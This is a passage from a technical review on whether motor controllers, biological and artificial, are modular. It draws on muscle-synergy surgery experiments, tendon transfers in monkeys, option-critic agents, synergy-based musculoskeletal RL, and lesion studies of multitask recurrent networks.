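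Participants may also have learned differently under the two kinds of surgery. Their first movements had larger errors after the experimenters removed a compatible surgery than after they removed an incompatible one. Such an aftereffect is a typical sign of automatic adaptation. Participants reacted more slowly while training under incompatible surgeries, which suggests they relied more on deliberate strategies.

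### Two surgeries with the same effect on the synergies

An experimenter can only design a surgery around the synergies that factorization finds, and those may differ from the real ones. Barradas, Kutch and colleagues (2019) showed how much this can matter in *When 90% of the variance is not enough*. They recorded ten arm muscles in 15 people and extracted three to five synergies per person. They then designed two incompatible surgeries for each person that had exactly the same effect on every synergy's pull. The "easy" surgery changed the individual muscles' pulls as little as possible, and the "hard" one changed them as much as possible.

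Over the first set of targets, the average direction error was 54.5° for the easy surgery and 81.4° for the hard one, but the errors should have been equal if the remaining muscle activity had been noise. (A cursor moving in a random direction would be off by 90° on average.) Barradas and colleagues then calculated where each person's normal muscle activity would have sent the cursor. When they shuffled the remaining activity between trials, the predicted errors were 66.4° and 72.4°, no longer significantly different. The remaining activity must therefore have varied systematically with the target. In further calculations, the difference between easy and hard surgeries persisted with up to eight synergies, which accounted for 98% of the variance on average.

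This is a serious problem for the view that the extracted synergies are the complete set of control elements. It is less of a problem for the 2013 result, because if people could use the leftover activity to push in the missing directions, incompatible surgeries would become easier and the difference in learning speed would shrink. The leftover activity may also explain why people found even compatible surgeries harder than a rotation of the force, which changes every muscle's pull by the same angle.

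### A model that can change its synergies

Dal'Bello and colleagues built a simulated learner to find out how people might acquire new synergies. It contains three parts that change with practice. A control policy $Z$ decides how strongly to recruit each synergy for a desired force, $W$ holds the synergies themselves, and a forward model $\hat H$ estimates how each muscle pulls on the cursor. For a desired force $f^*$, the muscle activity is

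$$m = WZ\,\Phi(f^*)$$

where $\Phi$ represents the desired force as a list of 121 numbers, each largest for forces near a particular value. After every trial the learner compares the actual force with the desired one, which gives the error $\delta f$, and compares its prediction with the actual force, which gives the prediction error $\delta f_p$. Apart from a small penalty on effort, the updates are

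$$\Delta Z=-\eta_Z\,W^T\hat H^T\delta f\,\Phi^T$$

$$\Delta W=-\eta_W\,\hat H^T\delta f\,\Phi^T Z^T$$

$$\Delta \hat H=-\eta_H\,\delta f_p\,m^T$$

Each $\eta$ is a learning rate. The term $\hat H^T\delta f$ converts an error in force into a correction for each muscle. If the forward model's estimate of a muscle's pull is wrong, the correction for that muscle will be wrong too.

The simulated arm had ten muscles and five synergies, and the researchers averaged results over 16 random versions of it. As expected from the six-muscle example, the error after an incompatible surgery did not fall when only the control policy could change. It fell modestly when only the synergies could change, and faster when both could. Even then, learning was slower than after a compatible surgery, and the fit of the old synergies declined more, as in people.

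The incompatible surgeries took longer to learn largely because of the forward model. When the learner had a perfect forward model from the start of the surgery, it learned incompatible surgeries about as fast as compatible ones. When the forward model never updated, the error rose above its starting level. The learning rates for synergies and recruitment were equal in these simulations ($\eta_W = \eta_Z = 0.05$), so the delay was not due to a lower learning rate for synergies.

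The six-muscle example shows why the forward model takes so long to learn. Each muscle's estimated pull changes in proportion to that muscle's activity, so if C and D are always equally active, their estimates change by the same amount. After the incompatible surgery, C and D together no longer pull upwards. The learner splits the correction equally between them and ends up estimating that C has no pull and D pulls left. C still pulls straight up, but the learner can only correct its estimate by activating C and D separately. Dal'Bello and colleagues found that random noise in the muscle commands sped up learning under incompatible surgeries, which fits this explanation.

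The model matches people only qualitatively. The researchers tested several combinations of learning rates and chose one partly because it reproduced the difference between the surgeries. The old synergies lost less of their fit in the model than in people, and recovered it more slowly after the surgery ended. Giving the model more synergies did not remove the discrepancy. The model also cannot correct a movement under way, so part of the gap may come from how experimenters measured the fit. When they analysed only the early phase of each movement in people, the loss was smaller and closer to the model's.

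The model starts with explicit synergies, so it can show that a modular controller is sufficient to produce the human results, but not that one is necessary.

### Crossed tendons in two monkeys

With real surgery, researchers don't have to simulate a muscle's pull, and they can follow an animal for months. In *Multi-timescale neural adaptation underlying long-term musculoskeletal reorganization*, Philipp, Hara and colleagues (2026) swapped the tendons of two forearm muscles in two macaques. One muscle normally straightens the fingers and the other bends them, so after the swap each moved the fingers the opposite way. Monkey A's task was to grip a rod, and Monkey B's was to pick food out of a groove.

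Grasping was poor at first. The time needed to form a grip rose from about 198 to 661 milliseconds in Monkey A and from 170 to 316 in Monkey B. It returned to normal after about 40 days in Monkey A and 48 in Monkey B. Badly aimed reaches took about 70 days to settle in Monkey A and 55 in Monkey B.

Before surgery, four synergies accounted for more than 80% of the variance in muscle activity, and two of them mainly bent or straightened the fingers. The muscle weights in these two synergies changed little after the surgery. On a scale where 0 means identical proportions, the average difference was 0.03 in Monkey A and 0.09 in Monkey B, compared with more than 0.60 between different synergies.

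Their timing changed much more. In the first recordings, about three to four weeks after surgery, the finger-straightening synergy was active when the monkeys needed to close the hand. In Monkey A, the finger-bending synergy made the opposite change. The evidence for this second change is weaker because Monkey B's electrode on the transferred bending muscle had failed. The new timing suited the new attachments of the two transferred muscles. But other muscles that straighten the fingers or wrist also changed their timing, although their tendons had not been moved, so they now opposed the grip instead of helping it.

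This is the study's best evidence that the nervous system adjusts some muscles as a group, since a controller that adjusted each muscle separately would not be expected to do the same. The grouping was incomplete, because some wrist muscles changed differently.

The original timing then returned, around day 66 in Monkey A and day 48 in Monkey B. Philipp and colleagues think the monkeys could abandon the exchange because they had gradually learned another way to open the hand. The tendons that straighten the fingers run over the back of the wrist, so bending the wrist tightens them and straightens the fingers. In Monkey B, wrist angle predicted none of the variation in finger angle before surgery but 58% of it around day 56. The evidence in Monkey A is indirect because the video was too coarse to measure joint angles. That monkey's wrist-bending synergy did shift to just before contact with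 the rod.

The researchers call the early exchange maladaptive because it coincided with the worst performance. That is plausible, but the monkeys would probably have performed worst soon after the operation whatever their muscles did. The study had no compatible surgery for comparison, and nobody calculated which forces the old synergies could still produce, so it doesn't test the prediction about learning speed.

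The monkeys' synergies stayed stable, whereas people in the virtual surgery experiments soon departed from theirs. The results may differ because the monkeys could open the hand by using an existing wrist synergy at a new time, but after an incompatible virtual surgery no mixture of the old synergies can move the cursor in the missing directions.

### New decoders for the motor cortex

A brain-computer interface uses a decoder to convert the activity of recorded neurons into the movement of a cursor. Experimenters can remap brain activity in much the same way by changing this decoder.

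Neurons in motor cortex tend to vary together, so their joint activity covers only a small part of the range that would be possible if they varied independently. Researchers call this part the neural manifold. Suppose two neurons almost always rise and fall together. If the experimenter reverses the cursor's response to their sum, the monkey only has to use a familiar pattern for a different target. But if the cursor starts to follow their difference, the monkey needs a pattern it hardly ever produces.

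Sadtler and others compared these two kinds of change in monkeys in 2014. Feulner, Perich and colleagues (2022) summarize the results in *Small, correlated changes in synaptic connectivity may facilitate rapid motor learning*. The monkeys learned new decoders within minutes when the familiar patterns were enough, but one session was too short for them to learn decoders that required new patterns. In a follow-up experiment, monkeys learned such decoders only with step-by-step training, which took just over nine days on average.

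The finding closely parallels the virtual surgery result, and it is important because it extends the asymmetry from muscles to cortical neurons. However, the manifold need not consist of modules. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* raises the same doubt as with muscles, that neural activity may have few dimensions because of the task. A pattern outside the manifold might then just be one that the task has never required.

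Stable patterns are also weaker evidence of fixed circuitry than they seem. Feulner and colleagues trained recurrent neural networks, in which neurons feed activity back to one another, to reach for eight targets. They then rotated the required movement by 30°. In some simulations only the inputs to the network could adapt, while in others only the connections inside it could. Both versions learned the rotation, and their neurons continued to vary together in nearly the same way. Learning the rotation changed the connections by 1–2% on average, compared with 4–31% during the original training.

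These networks had separate parts for two cortical areas, but the parts were not skills or synergies. The result is also relevant to the monkeys with crossed tendons. Their synergies kept the same proportions, but the connections behind them may have changed.

### Can slow learning occur without modules?

The argument from virtual surgery depends on two predictions. A modular controller should learn incompatible surgeries more slowly than compatible ones, and a non-modular controller should learn both equally fast. The experiments support the first prediction, but they are strong evidence for modules only if the second is also right.

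*Theoretical limits on the speed of learning inverse models* (Barradas, Koike and Schweighofer, 2022) offers a way to check it. Many models of motor learning use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the controller in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If the steps are too large, the learner overshoots and the error grows. The steepest direction of the error surface sets the largest safe step, and with steps of that size, the shallowest direction takes longest to learn.

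An error surface with similar curvature in every direction allows faster learning. Suppose the curvature is 10 for horizontal errors and 1 for vertical ones. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies an error by one minus a tenth of the curvature. The horizontal error disappears in one step, but 35% of the vertical error remains after ten. A learning rate above 0.2 would make the horizontal error grow.

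If a learner adjusts the six muscles separately, its curvatures in the horizontal and vertical directions are the diagonal entries of $HH^T$. These are 4 and 6 before surgery and after either surgery, because each surgery only redistributes the same six pulls. A learner that adjusts only the commands to the synergies has curvatures of 6 and 8 before surgery and after the compatible surgery. After the incompatible surgery, its curvatures are 6 and 0, so it can't learn to push up or down.

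This supports the original prediction, as does a 2023 simulation study by Barradas and others that Dal'Bello and colleagues discuss. In that study, a non-modular learner mastered incompatible surgeries slightly faster than compatible ones, while a modular learner was slower on the incompatible ones. But the simulation assumed that the learner already knew how each muscle pulled after the surgery. Without that knowledge, a controller with no modules could face the same difficulty as the simulated learner that couldn't tell C from D. If it had always activated C and D together, perhaps because that took the least effort, it would have no experience of what either muscle does alone.

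*Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* trained a recurrent network to reach for eight targets and then abruptly changed the decoder that converted its activity into movement. Errors were larger when the change took the activity outside the network's manifold than when the activity stayed inside. The network had no designed-in synergies, and the result held even when nothing forced the activity to stay within a few dimensions. However, the perturbation left the recurrent connections unchanged, so the errors mainly reflect how well the old activity suited the new decoder rather than how fast a network would relearn.

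These results weaken the argument that slow learning is evidence of modules, but they don't refute it. The human experiments are good evidence against a controller that quickly finds the best activation for every muscle, but weaker evidence against one that has no modules and has learned little about the muscle patterns it rarely uses. A useful control would be a version of the Dal'Bello model that sets each muscle separately but still has to learn its forward model by practice. If it learned both kinds of surgery at the same speed, the case for modules would be much stronger.

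### Remapping a robot's motors

The same test could be applied to a trained policy, with the advantage that researchers can examine and copy the policy at every stage. They would insert a fixed matrix $T$ between the policy's commands $a$ and the commands $u$ that reach the motors:

$$u = Ta$$

The robot would need to have more motors than the task requires, as a seven-joint arm does when it only has to place its hand at a point in space. Otherwise there may be no unused patterns that could solve the task. The researchers would record the policy's commands in several tasks and extract the patterns that account for most of the variance. They could then choose one matrix that lets those patterns still solve the tasks and another that doesn't. They should use a trajectory optimizer to confirm that the robot can earn the same reward in both cases, with similar changes to its commands.

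They would then resume training and measure how much practice the policy needs to recover. Testing an agent with built-in synergies would show how large the delay is when modules are known to be present. Testing a standard network trained to the same level on the same tasks would show how much delay arises without built-in modules. Freshly initialized networks should learn to control both remapped robots equally fast. If they don't, one of the robots is simply harder to control.

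Artificial networks can also adapt to a remapping by changing only their final layer, which could hide any modules. In many policies, this layer multiplies the network's internal activity $h$ by a matrix $L$ to produce the commands, so $a = Lh$. Replacing $L$ with $T^{-1}L$ exactly cancels any invertible remapping $T$ without changing the earlier layers. Training might find this solution or something close to it. Freezing the final layer would force the policy to adapt by changing $h$ instead.

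Remapping could also provide the retraining test that separates agents A and B. The researchers could remap only the gripper's motors, freeze the final layer, and retrain the policy on dropping the can into the bin. The drawer grip, tested under the same remapping without further practice, should improve only if the two tasks share a gripper routine. An improvement would not be conclusive, because the policy might have learned a general correction in another layer that both tasks use. To rule that out, the researchers would have to find the weights that changed and show that restoring their old values spoils the grip in both tasks but leaves the arm's movements intact.

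## Agents built with options or synergies

Some agents have modules because a designer built them in. These might be several sub-policies that the agent chooses between, or a set of synergies through which it must control its muscles. Researchers can remove or alter these modules to measure what they contribute. However, a module that the designer calls a skill may turn out to do something else.

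### How option-critic learns

In 2017, Bacon and others introduced option-critic, which learns its options from reward. Each option has a termination function, which gives the probability that the option stops in each state. When an option stops, a selector picks the next one. In the small-scale version, the selector usually picks the option with the highest estimated value, but one time in ten it picks at random.

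Two sets of estimates guide the learning. $Q_\Omega(s,o)$ is the total future reward the agent expects from running option $o$ in state $s$, and $Q_U(s,o,a)$ is what it expects from taking action $a$ there under the same option. After each action, the option's policy changes in proportion to

$$Q_U(s,o,a)-Q_\Omega(s,o)$$

so an action that looks better than the option's usual result becomes more likely. The termination function depends on a comparison between options:

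$$A_\Omega(s,o)=Q_\Omega(s,o)-\max_{o'}Q_\Omega(s,o')$$

If another option has a higher value than the running one, $A_\Omega$ is negative, and the running option becomes more likely to stop in that state.

Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, point out that $A_\Omega$ can never be positive, because the running option is itself one of the options in the maximum. Suppose that, in a doorway, option A is worth 0.90 and option B is worth 0.91. While A is running, $A_\Omega$ is −0.01, so A becomes slightly more likely to stop there. While B is running, $A_\Omega$ is zero, so B's stopping probability doesn't change. If the estimates later swap, B's stopping probability rises too, but A's doesn't come back down. Over long training, options therefore tend to shrink until they last a single step. Harb and colleagues tried to prevent this by penalizing the agent for each switch, and Harutyunyan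 and colleagues by training termination on a different objective.

Options can also collapse in the opposite way, with one option handling the whole task. If one option happens to improve first, the selector picks it more often, so it gets more practice than the others and improves further. Reward alone does little to prevent this, because one option's policy can choose any action in any state, so it could solve the task by itself. After either kind of collapse, a diagram of the agent would still show a selector and a set of skills.

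### Hierarchy as a way to explore

Hierarchical agents clearly outperformed ordinary ones on some hard tasks. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) investigated why in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, using a simulated four-legged robot that had to get through mazes and push blocks. In their best hierarchical agent, a higher-level policy chose a nearby location every ten steps, and a lower-level policy moved the joints to get there. Ordinary agents made almost no progress on the same tasks.

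The hierarchy might have made learning easier, since choosing locations is simpler than choosing joint torques and involves fewer decisions. Or it might have improved exploration, since a robot that heads for a location covers more ground than one that moves its joints at random. To separate these explanations, Nachum and colleagues trained an ordinary agent on 70% its own experience and 30% the hierarchical agent's. When it learned from rewards summed over several steps, it performed about as well as the hierarchical agent, with a slight drop in one maze. An ordinary agent that used summed rewards without the hierarchical agent's experience still failed.

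Nachum and colleagues then tried to get the same exploration without a hierarchy. One method trained five ordinary policies on the same reward and switched between them at random every few steps. Another alternated between a policy that pursued the reward and a policy that walked to random locations. Each method matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. They concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy came from exploration.

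However, the hierarchical agent and both substitutes performed worse when the researchers merged their separate policy networks into one network with several outputs. The study did not test transfer to new tasks, where reusable skills should help most, and it covered only a few of the hierarchical methods available in 2019.

### Options that last one step

Liu and Jing asked a similar question about option-critic. The method's original demonstration used FourRooms, a grid of 104 cells with the goal in a doorway, and agents with more options reached the goal faster. But adding options also adds separately trained policies and gives the selector more to choose from, so the improvement may not come from having skills that last several steps.

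To isolate the effect of duration, Liu and Jing forced every option to end after one step. They froze the trained policies and calculated the expected number of steps to the goal, up to a limit of 1,000. The table gives averages over 350 training runs and five versions of the grid with different random disturbances to movement. The agents received a fixed penalty for every step.

| Agent | 1 option | 2 options | 4 options | 8 options |
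|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned termination | 962.5 | 821.4 | 377.2 | 117.4 |
| Options end at every step | 963.2 | 822.3 | 384.4 | 122.5 |
| Options end at every step, with random actions during training | 36.5 | 45.2 | 55.1 | 85.0 |

The first two rows are almost the same, and no difference between them is statistically clear. An option that ends after every step isn't a skill in the usual sense, so extended skills don't explain the gain from adding options.

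The original demonstration counted steps late in training, with reward given only for reaching the goal. On this measure, the effect of learned termination changed with the number of options. Compared with ending options at every step, it cut the number of steps by 12–24% with two options, made little difference with four, and added 11–37% with eight.

Liu and Jing explain this mathematically. Termination learning tends towards a rule that stops the running option unless continuing is worth more than switching. If the selector and the termination test use the same estimates, the running option can't be worth more than the best option, so it always stops and the rule has no effect. But if the selector also favours options it has rarely tried, the test can block it from trying them.

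In one of their examples, a good option gives a reward of 1 three quarters of the time and 0 otherwise, while a bad option always gives 0.5. If the good option gives 0 on its first two tries, its estimated value is zero. The selector later proposes it again because the agent has tried it so little. But the termination test compares only the estimates, so it keeps the bad option running, and the agent never discovers its mistake. With more options, the selector has more to try, which would explain why learned termination did worst with eight. The rule can also help by preventing wasted trials of a bad option.

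### Why a single option failed

The third row of the table shows that a single option can solve the task well. Liu and Jing trace its usual failure to a setting in the original algorithm that multiplies the estimated advantage of an action by 250 before it affects the policy. This makes each option strongly favor one action very quickly. If four actions start out equally likely, an estimated advantage of 0.008 for one of them raises its probability from 25% to 71%, and 0.032 raises it to 99.9%.

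Early estimates are mostly wrong, so the option may settle on almost any action. It then rarely tries the alternatives and can't learn that they are better. Liu and Jing call a state necrotic for an option if the option has settled there on an action that no optimal policy would take.

They tested whether adding random actions during training could repair agents that received a reward only at the goal. After 500 training episodes, they copied each agent and continued training both copies, one as before and the other with a random action a tenth of the time. They then tested both copies with these random actions switched off, so any difference had to come from what the agents had learned. With one option, the copies trained as before needed 306.7 steps on average, and those trained with the added random actions needed 55.4. All 350 runs improved.

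With eight options, the unchanged copies needed 56.4 steps and the repaired ones 60.4. A single repaired option did about as well as eight unchanged ones.

### Spare copies instead of skills

In one of the noisier versions of the grid, Liu and Jing found that adding options made it less likely that every option would fail in the same state. That chance fell from 59% with one option to 37% with two, 16% with four and 4% with eight. The expected number of steps fell from 960 to 221. The individual options were no better on average, since 59% of states were necrotic for a single option and the average for each of the eight was also 59%.

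All eight options failed together in 4% of states, about what six independent options would give. Eight independent options would have done so in 1.5%. The agent also did not use all of this coverage, because in 43% of states the selector's preferred option was necrotic even though a usable one was available.

These options are close to the opposite of reused skills. Each one is a faulty attempt at the whole task, and having eight helps because their faults differ. They resemble agent B, which has two copies of the gripper routine, more than agent A. The options are real parts of the agent, but they mostly serve as backups for one another. Once random actions repaired the fault, adding more options made performance worse.

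The result is limited to one algorithm, mostly in one small grid, and measuring necrosis requires knowing the optimal actions. Neural-network versions tested in a continuous form of the same rooms supported the account of exploration. With one option they took nearly 1,000 steps, compared with 250–299 when they sometimes acted at random and 156–207 with a bonus for varied actions. One of these networks used a much less extreme setting and still failed without the extra exploration. But the networks' results on termination varied too much to show whether it helped.

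The goal also never moved, which makes FourRooms a poor test of whether skills transfer. Klissarov and colleagues argue that discovering a hierarchy takes computation and experience, and that the agent has to make up for this by using the hierarchy later. An agent with one fixed goal has little opportunity to do so.

### Synergies as a layer between policy and muscles

Synergies have done better in agents with muscles. Berg, Caggiano and Kumar (2023), in *SAR*, trained a simulated hand with 39 muscles to turn objects to a target orientation. SAR stands for synergistic action representation. The method has four steps:

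1. Train an ordinary policy on an easier version of the task, with eight objects.
2. Record its muscle activity and extract 20 synergies, using principal component analysis followed by independent component analysis.
3. Place these synergies between a new policy and the muscles.
4. Train the new policy on 100 objects.

The new policy outputs 20 synergy commands and 39 separate muscle commands at each moment. The activation the muscles receive is a weighted sum:

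$$a=\varphi\,a_{\text{syn}}+(1-\varphi)\,a_{\text{ind}}$$

Here $a_{\text{syn}}$ is the muscle pattern that the synergy commands produce, $a_{\text{ind}}$ holds the separate muscle commands, and $\varphi$ was 0.66. The policy therefore has 59 outputs for 39 muscles. Its synergies make coordinated patterns easy to produce, but they don't reduce the number of commands, the benefit usually claimed for them.

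This policy succeeded in more than 70% of trials. After the same total amount of training, a policy with no synergies stayed below 20%, as did one that kept the weights from the easier task and continued learning. Earlier practice alone was therefore not enough. A policy with random patterns in place of the synergies also failed. A policy that used only synergies succeeded in less than 60% of trials, so the separate muscle commands contributed too.

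Berg and colleagues also changed $\varphi$ after training, and success fell below 25% when the synergies had little or no weight. This suggests that the trained policy depended on them. But lowering $\varphi$ also raises the separate muscle commands from about a third of their full value to their full value, which could disrupt the movement by itself. A cleaner test would remove the synergies while keeping the other commands at their trained strength.

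The results with a pair of legs are harder to explain as the reuse of a skill, because Berg and colleagues took the synergies from a policy that had practised walking but could not yet walk. A new policy that controlled the 80 leg muscles only through these synergies travelled 11.7 metres, compared with 0.8 for ordinary training. On hills, stairs, uneven ground and a diagonal course, new policies with the same synergies averaged about 8 metres, compared with 0.5 for ordinary training.

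Although the first policy had no walking skill to pass on, its muscle activity may have contained combinations that move the legs effectively. An untrained policy using these combinations would explore real movements instead of making muscles work against each other. This would fit Nachum and colleagues' findings on hierarchy, but Berg and colleagues did not test exploration separately.

### Groups taken from the body

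Useful synergies can also come from changes in muscle length, without any muscle activity. In *DynSyn*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2024) moved the joints of simulated bodies at random speeds with the muscles inactive and recorded how each muscle's length changed. They then grouped the muscles whose lengths changed together. The policy sends one command to each group and adds a correction for individual muscles. This correction can grow larger as training goes on.

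The method learned faster than three others on tasks that included walking, grasping a bottle and running as an ostrich. It was the only one of the four that performed well when controlling a 700-muscle human body to imitate a recorded walk.

The grouping comes from the same geometry that Kutch and Valero-Cuevas used to cast doubt on synergies in people. That geometry is useful to a designer because muscles that stretch together usually have similar effects, so it makes sense to try activating them together.

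Correct grouping explains only part of the benefit. On a walking task with 100 muscles, He and colleagues also tried random groups. These did worse than the groups based on length and gave less consistent results, but still outperformed the same learning algorithm without groups. He and colleagues suggest that the corrections for individual muscles may be responsible. Another possibility is that any shared command produces larger movements early in training than 100 unrelated ones do. Random patterns failed in SAR, so the benefit probably depends on how the method uses the groups.

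### Walking with and without synergies

Synergies can lower the reward an agent earns and still be useful, as Park, Ahn and colleagues (2026) showed in *Muscle Synergy Priors Enhance Biomechanical Fidelity in Predictive Musculoskeletal Locomotion Simulation*. They trained a simulated body with 90 muscles to walk at different speeds and on slopes. One controller set every muscle separately. The other drove the 40 muscles of each leg through ten synergies, with ten further commands for the trunk and pelvis.

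Both controllers learned to walk. The independent controller earned more reward both early in training and at the end, in contrast to SAR's walking result. The studies used different body models, rewards and amounts of training (75 million steps here, 3 million for SAR), so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. The higher final reward is less surprising than the early lead, because synergies limit the muscle patterns a controller can produce.

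The synergy controller walked more like a person than the independent controller did. Park and colleagues compared joint angles, joint torques and ground forces in each phase of a stride with recordings of people, and measured each error against the typical difference between two people. The independent controller's error was more than three times that difference in 23 cases, including seven where it was more than five times. The synergy controller's error was more than three times the difference in seven cases and never more than five times. The synergy controller's timing of muscle activity was also within the human range for all eight muscles they checked, while the independent controller's was outside it for five. The synergy controller was worse in some respects, including the angle of the hip.

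This does not show that people use synergies too. Park and colleagues recorded one man's movements and calculated the muscle activity that would produce them with the least effort. The synergies came from this calculated activity, not from recordings of his muscles. De Groote and colleagues had used much the same calculation as a controller with no synergies. The ten patterns therefore combine information about how a person walks with an assumption about effort, which could make the simulation more realistic whether or not the man's nervous system grouped his muscles.

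### The same methods on 22 tasks

Synergies helped with some kinds of task and not others in Ou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MSK-Bench*. The benchmark uses a simulated body with 416 muscles and 22 tasks. Ou and colleagues compared DynSyn, running on a standard algorithm called SAC, with SAC alone and with DepRL, a method that improves exploration without grouping muscles:

| Tasks | DynSyn | DepRL | SAC alone |
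|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping balance or posture (6 tasks) | 57% | 50% | 42% |
| Walking, running and similar (6 tasks) | 81% | 41% | 0% |
| Handling objects or terrain (10 tasks) | 31% | 51% | 3% |
| Average over all 22 | 52% | 48% | 13% |
| Tasks with any success | 16 | 22 | 4 |

DynSyn had the highest average because of its results in locomotion, but it failed completely on six tasks, whereas DepRL had some success on all of them. Both scored far higher than SAC alone. Better exploration can therefore produce much of the improvement without muscle groups, though grouping seems to help with movements like walking and running. Ou and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task, so the scores don't show whether one agent would use the same groups in several tasks.

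In a smaller study, Ou and colleagues compressed the 416 muscle commands using a network trained on the actions of an expert policy. Learning improved with 128 commands and got worse with 64, 32 or 16. The compression had mixed effects on muscle activity during walking. Compared with reward-based training, it raised the correlation with human recordings from 0.84 to 0.95 for a muscle at the back of the thigh, but lowered it from 0.73 to 0.21 for one at the front. Using fewer commands therefore doesn't automatically make the gait more human-like. Park's synergies came from human movement, which may be why they had a more consistent effect.

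### From built-in modules to ordinary agents

These experiments show that giving an agent a module can help it learn. They do not settle whether agents would develop such a module on their own, and in one experiment the agents that were not given one apparently did not develop it.

He and Ciocarlie (2021), in *Discovering Synergies for Robot Manipulation with Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot hand with 20 degrees of freedom to turn four kinds of valve. Each task had its own policy, but all four policies acted through a shared layer of synergies learned at the same time. Three synergies were enough for all four tasks. The researchers then froze the layer, and the hand learned further tasks through it. One of these tasks gave a reward only when the valve reached a target position. The agent with synergies found its first reward within a few steps, while an agent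 without them took more than 40,000.

For comparison, He and Ciocarlie trained ordinary policies separately on the four valves and applied principal component analysis to the policies' actions. Three components accounted for only 41.5% of the variance, and six for 62.8%. New policies restricted to those six components learned only two of the four tasks. So three synergies could solve all four tasks, but ordinary training did not produce such a solution.

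This doesn't prove that the ordinary agents had no modules. The analysis combined data from four separately trained policies, and each could have had a few patterns that differed from the others'. A single ordinary policy trained on all four valves would be a fairer test, because it could have used the same patterns for different valves. Chai and Hayashibe did find that synergy level rose within single agents, but stronger evidence would have to come from inside an ordinary network, as with the subgoal controllers that researchers have found in sequence models.

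Tasks can also share a layer but use different parts of it. He and Ciocarlie repeated the experiment with four more varied tasks, which were turning a die, pulling a weight, turning a valve and driving a screw. Four linear synergies were no longer enough, but six were. The tasks now tended to use different regions of the space of synergy commands, and those for the die and the valve overlapped only slightly. All the commands still passed through the same layer, so damaging it would probably have impaired every task. But that would not show that the tasks had a grip or any other particular movement in common, much as with the cable to the gripper's motor.

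## Lesions and subspaces in networks trained on many tasks

Unlike He and Ciocarlie's four separate policies, a single network that learns many tasks can share parts between them. In 2019, Yang and others trained one recurrent network on 20 tasks like those neuroscientists give monkeys, such as pointing in a remembered direction, pointing the opposite way, or reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. A rule input indicated the current task. Nothing in the network's design divided it into modules.

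### Clusters of units

Yang's team compared how much the activity of each unit, or artificial neuron, varied during different tasks. For unit $i$ and tasks A and B, their measure is

$$\mathrm{FTV}_i(A,B)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_A(h_i)-\mathrm{Var}_B(h_i)}{\mathrm{Var}_A(h_i)+\mathrm{Var}_B(h_i)}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_A(h_i)$ is the variance of the unit's activity across trials of task A. A unit with a variance of 9 in task A and 1 in task B scores 0.8, and a unit that varies equally in both scores zero. Many units fell into clusters that varied mainly in certain groups of tasks. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, describe what happened when Yang's team silenced a cluster. Performance fell on all the tasks that involved a particular computation, while other tasks were unaffected.

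The clusters depended on the activation function, which converts a unit's total input into its activity. They appeared with softplus, which gives only positive values, but not with tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1. Saha and colleagues found the same contrast in networks trained on 11 tasks. For two tasks that shared no computation, 74% of softplus units scored above 0.5 or below −0.5, compared with 30% of tanh units.

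Driscoll and colleagues found similar clusters of tasks in both kinds of network, so they think the difference is in where the modules lie. Two computations interfere least if their activity patterns are at right angles, meaning that the unit-by-unit products of the patterns sum to zero. If no unit can be negative, no product can be negative, so the sum is zero only if no unit is active in both patterns. Training that penalizes high activity therefore pushes the two computations into different units. Tanh allows negative activity, so the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles even though both use both units. A search for specialized units would miss modules arranged this way.

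### Fixed points and dynamical motifs

Yang's lesions did not explain why damage was so selective. Driscoll and colleagues looked for the reason in how a network's activity changes over time. Leaving out noise, their networks follow

$$\tau\frac{dh}{dt}=-h+\sigma(W_{\mathrm{rec}}h+W_{\mathrm{in}}u+b)$$

Here $h$ lists the activity of all the units, $u$ holds the inputs, $\sigma$ is the activation function and $\tau$ sets how quickly the activity changes. The matrix $W_{\mathrm{rec}}$ contains the connections between units, $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ contains the connections from the inputs, and $b$ holds a constant for each unit. The inputs are constant within one period of a trial, such as the delay after a stimulus disappears, so the equation determines how the activity will change from any starting state.

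A fixed point is a state in which the activity stops changing. To find fixed points, Driscoll and colleagues did the following:

1. Hold the inputs at their values for one period of a task.
2. Pick a state and adjust it numerically to make the network's next step as small as possible.
3. Keep the states from which the network barely moves.
4. Approximate the network near each of these states with a linear system, to see which small disturbances fade, grow or persist.

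Activity near a stable fixed point moves towards it, while an unstable one pushes activity away in at least one direction. In a task that required remembering a direction, the fixed points formed a ring. The activity stayed wherever it settled on the ring, and its position stored the direction. When the network had to respond, the ring rotated into dimensions of its activity that affect the output. In tasks that required remembering one of two categories, the network used two stable points, and an unstable point pushed activity away from the boundary between the categories. Driscoll and colleagues call such structures dynamical motifs.

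To test whether two tasks share a motif, they changed the rule input from one task's value to the other's in small steps and found the fixed points at each step. They counted the motif as shared if the relevant fixed point moved smoothly and did not switch between stable and unstable. Pointing to a remembered direction and pointing the opposite way shared the ring. The two tasks differed while the stimulus was on, when the network's activity moved towards opposite sides of the ring. For other pairs of tasks, the fixed point jumped suddenly, which suggests separate motifs. The method is better at showing that tasks share a motif than at showing that they don't, because a different series of intermediate inputs might have connected the fixed points smoothly.

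Networks nearly ten times larger, trained without noise, also shared motifs, which suggests that the sharing isn't just a result of having too few units.

### Damage that follows a shared ingredient

Driscoll and colleagues then trained networks on 15 tasks, dropping five of Yang's to simplify the inputs. In a network with 128 units, they grouped the units by how much they varied in each period of each task, then silenced one group at a time for whole trials. The table shows examples from six lesions:

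| Job of the silenced units | Task impaired | Task spared |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed response | Pointing after a delay, in the same or the opposite direction | Pointing at once |
| Opposite direction | Pointing opposite to a remembered stimulus | Pointing to a remembered stimulus |
| First input channel | Comparing strengths on channel 1 | Comparing strengths on channel 2 |
| Second input channel | Comparing strengths on channel 2 | Comparing strengths on channel 1 |
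| Memory for a category | Matching stimuli by category | Comparing strengths on channel 1 |
| Memory for a direction | Comparing strengths on channel 1 | Matching stimuli by category |

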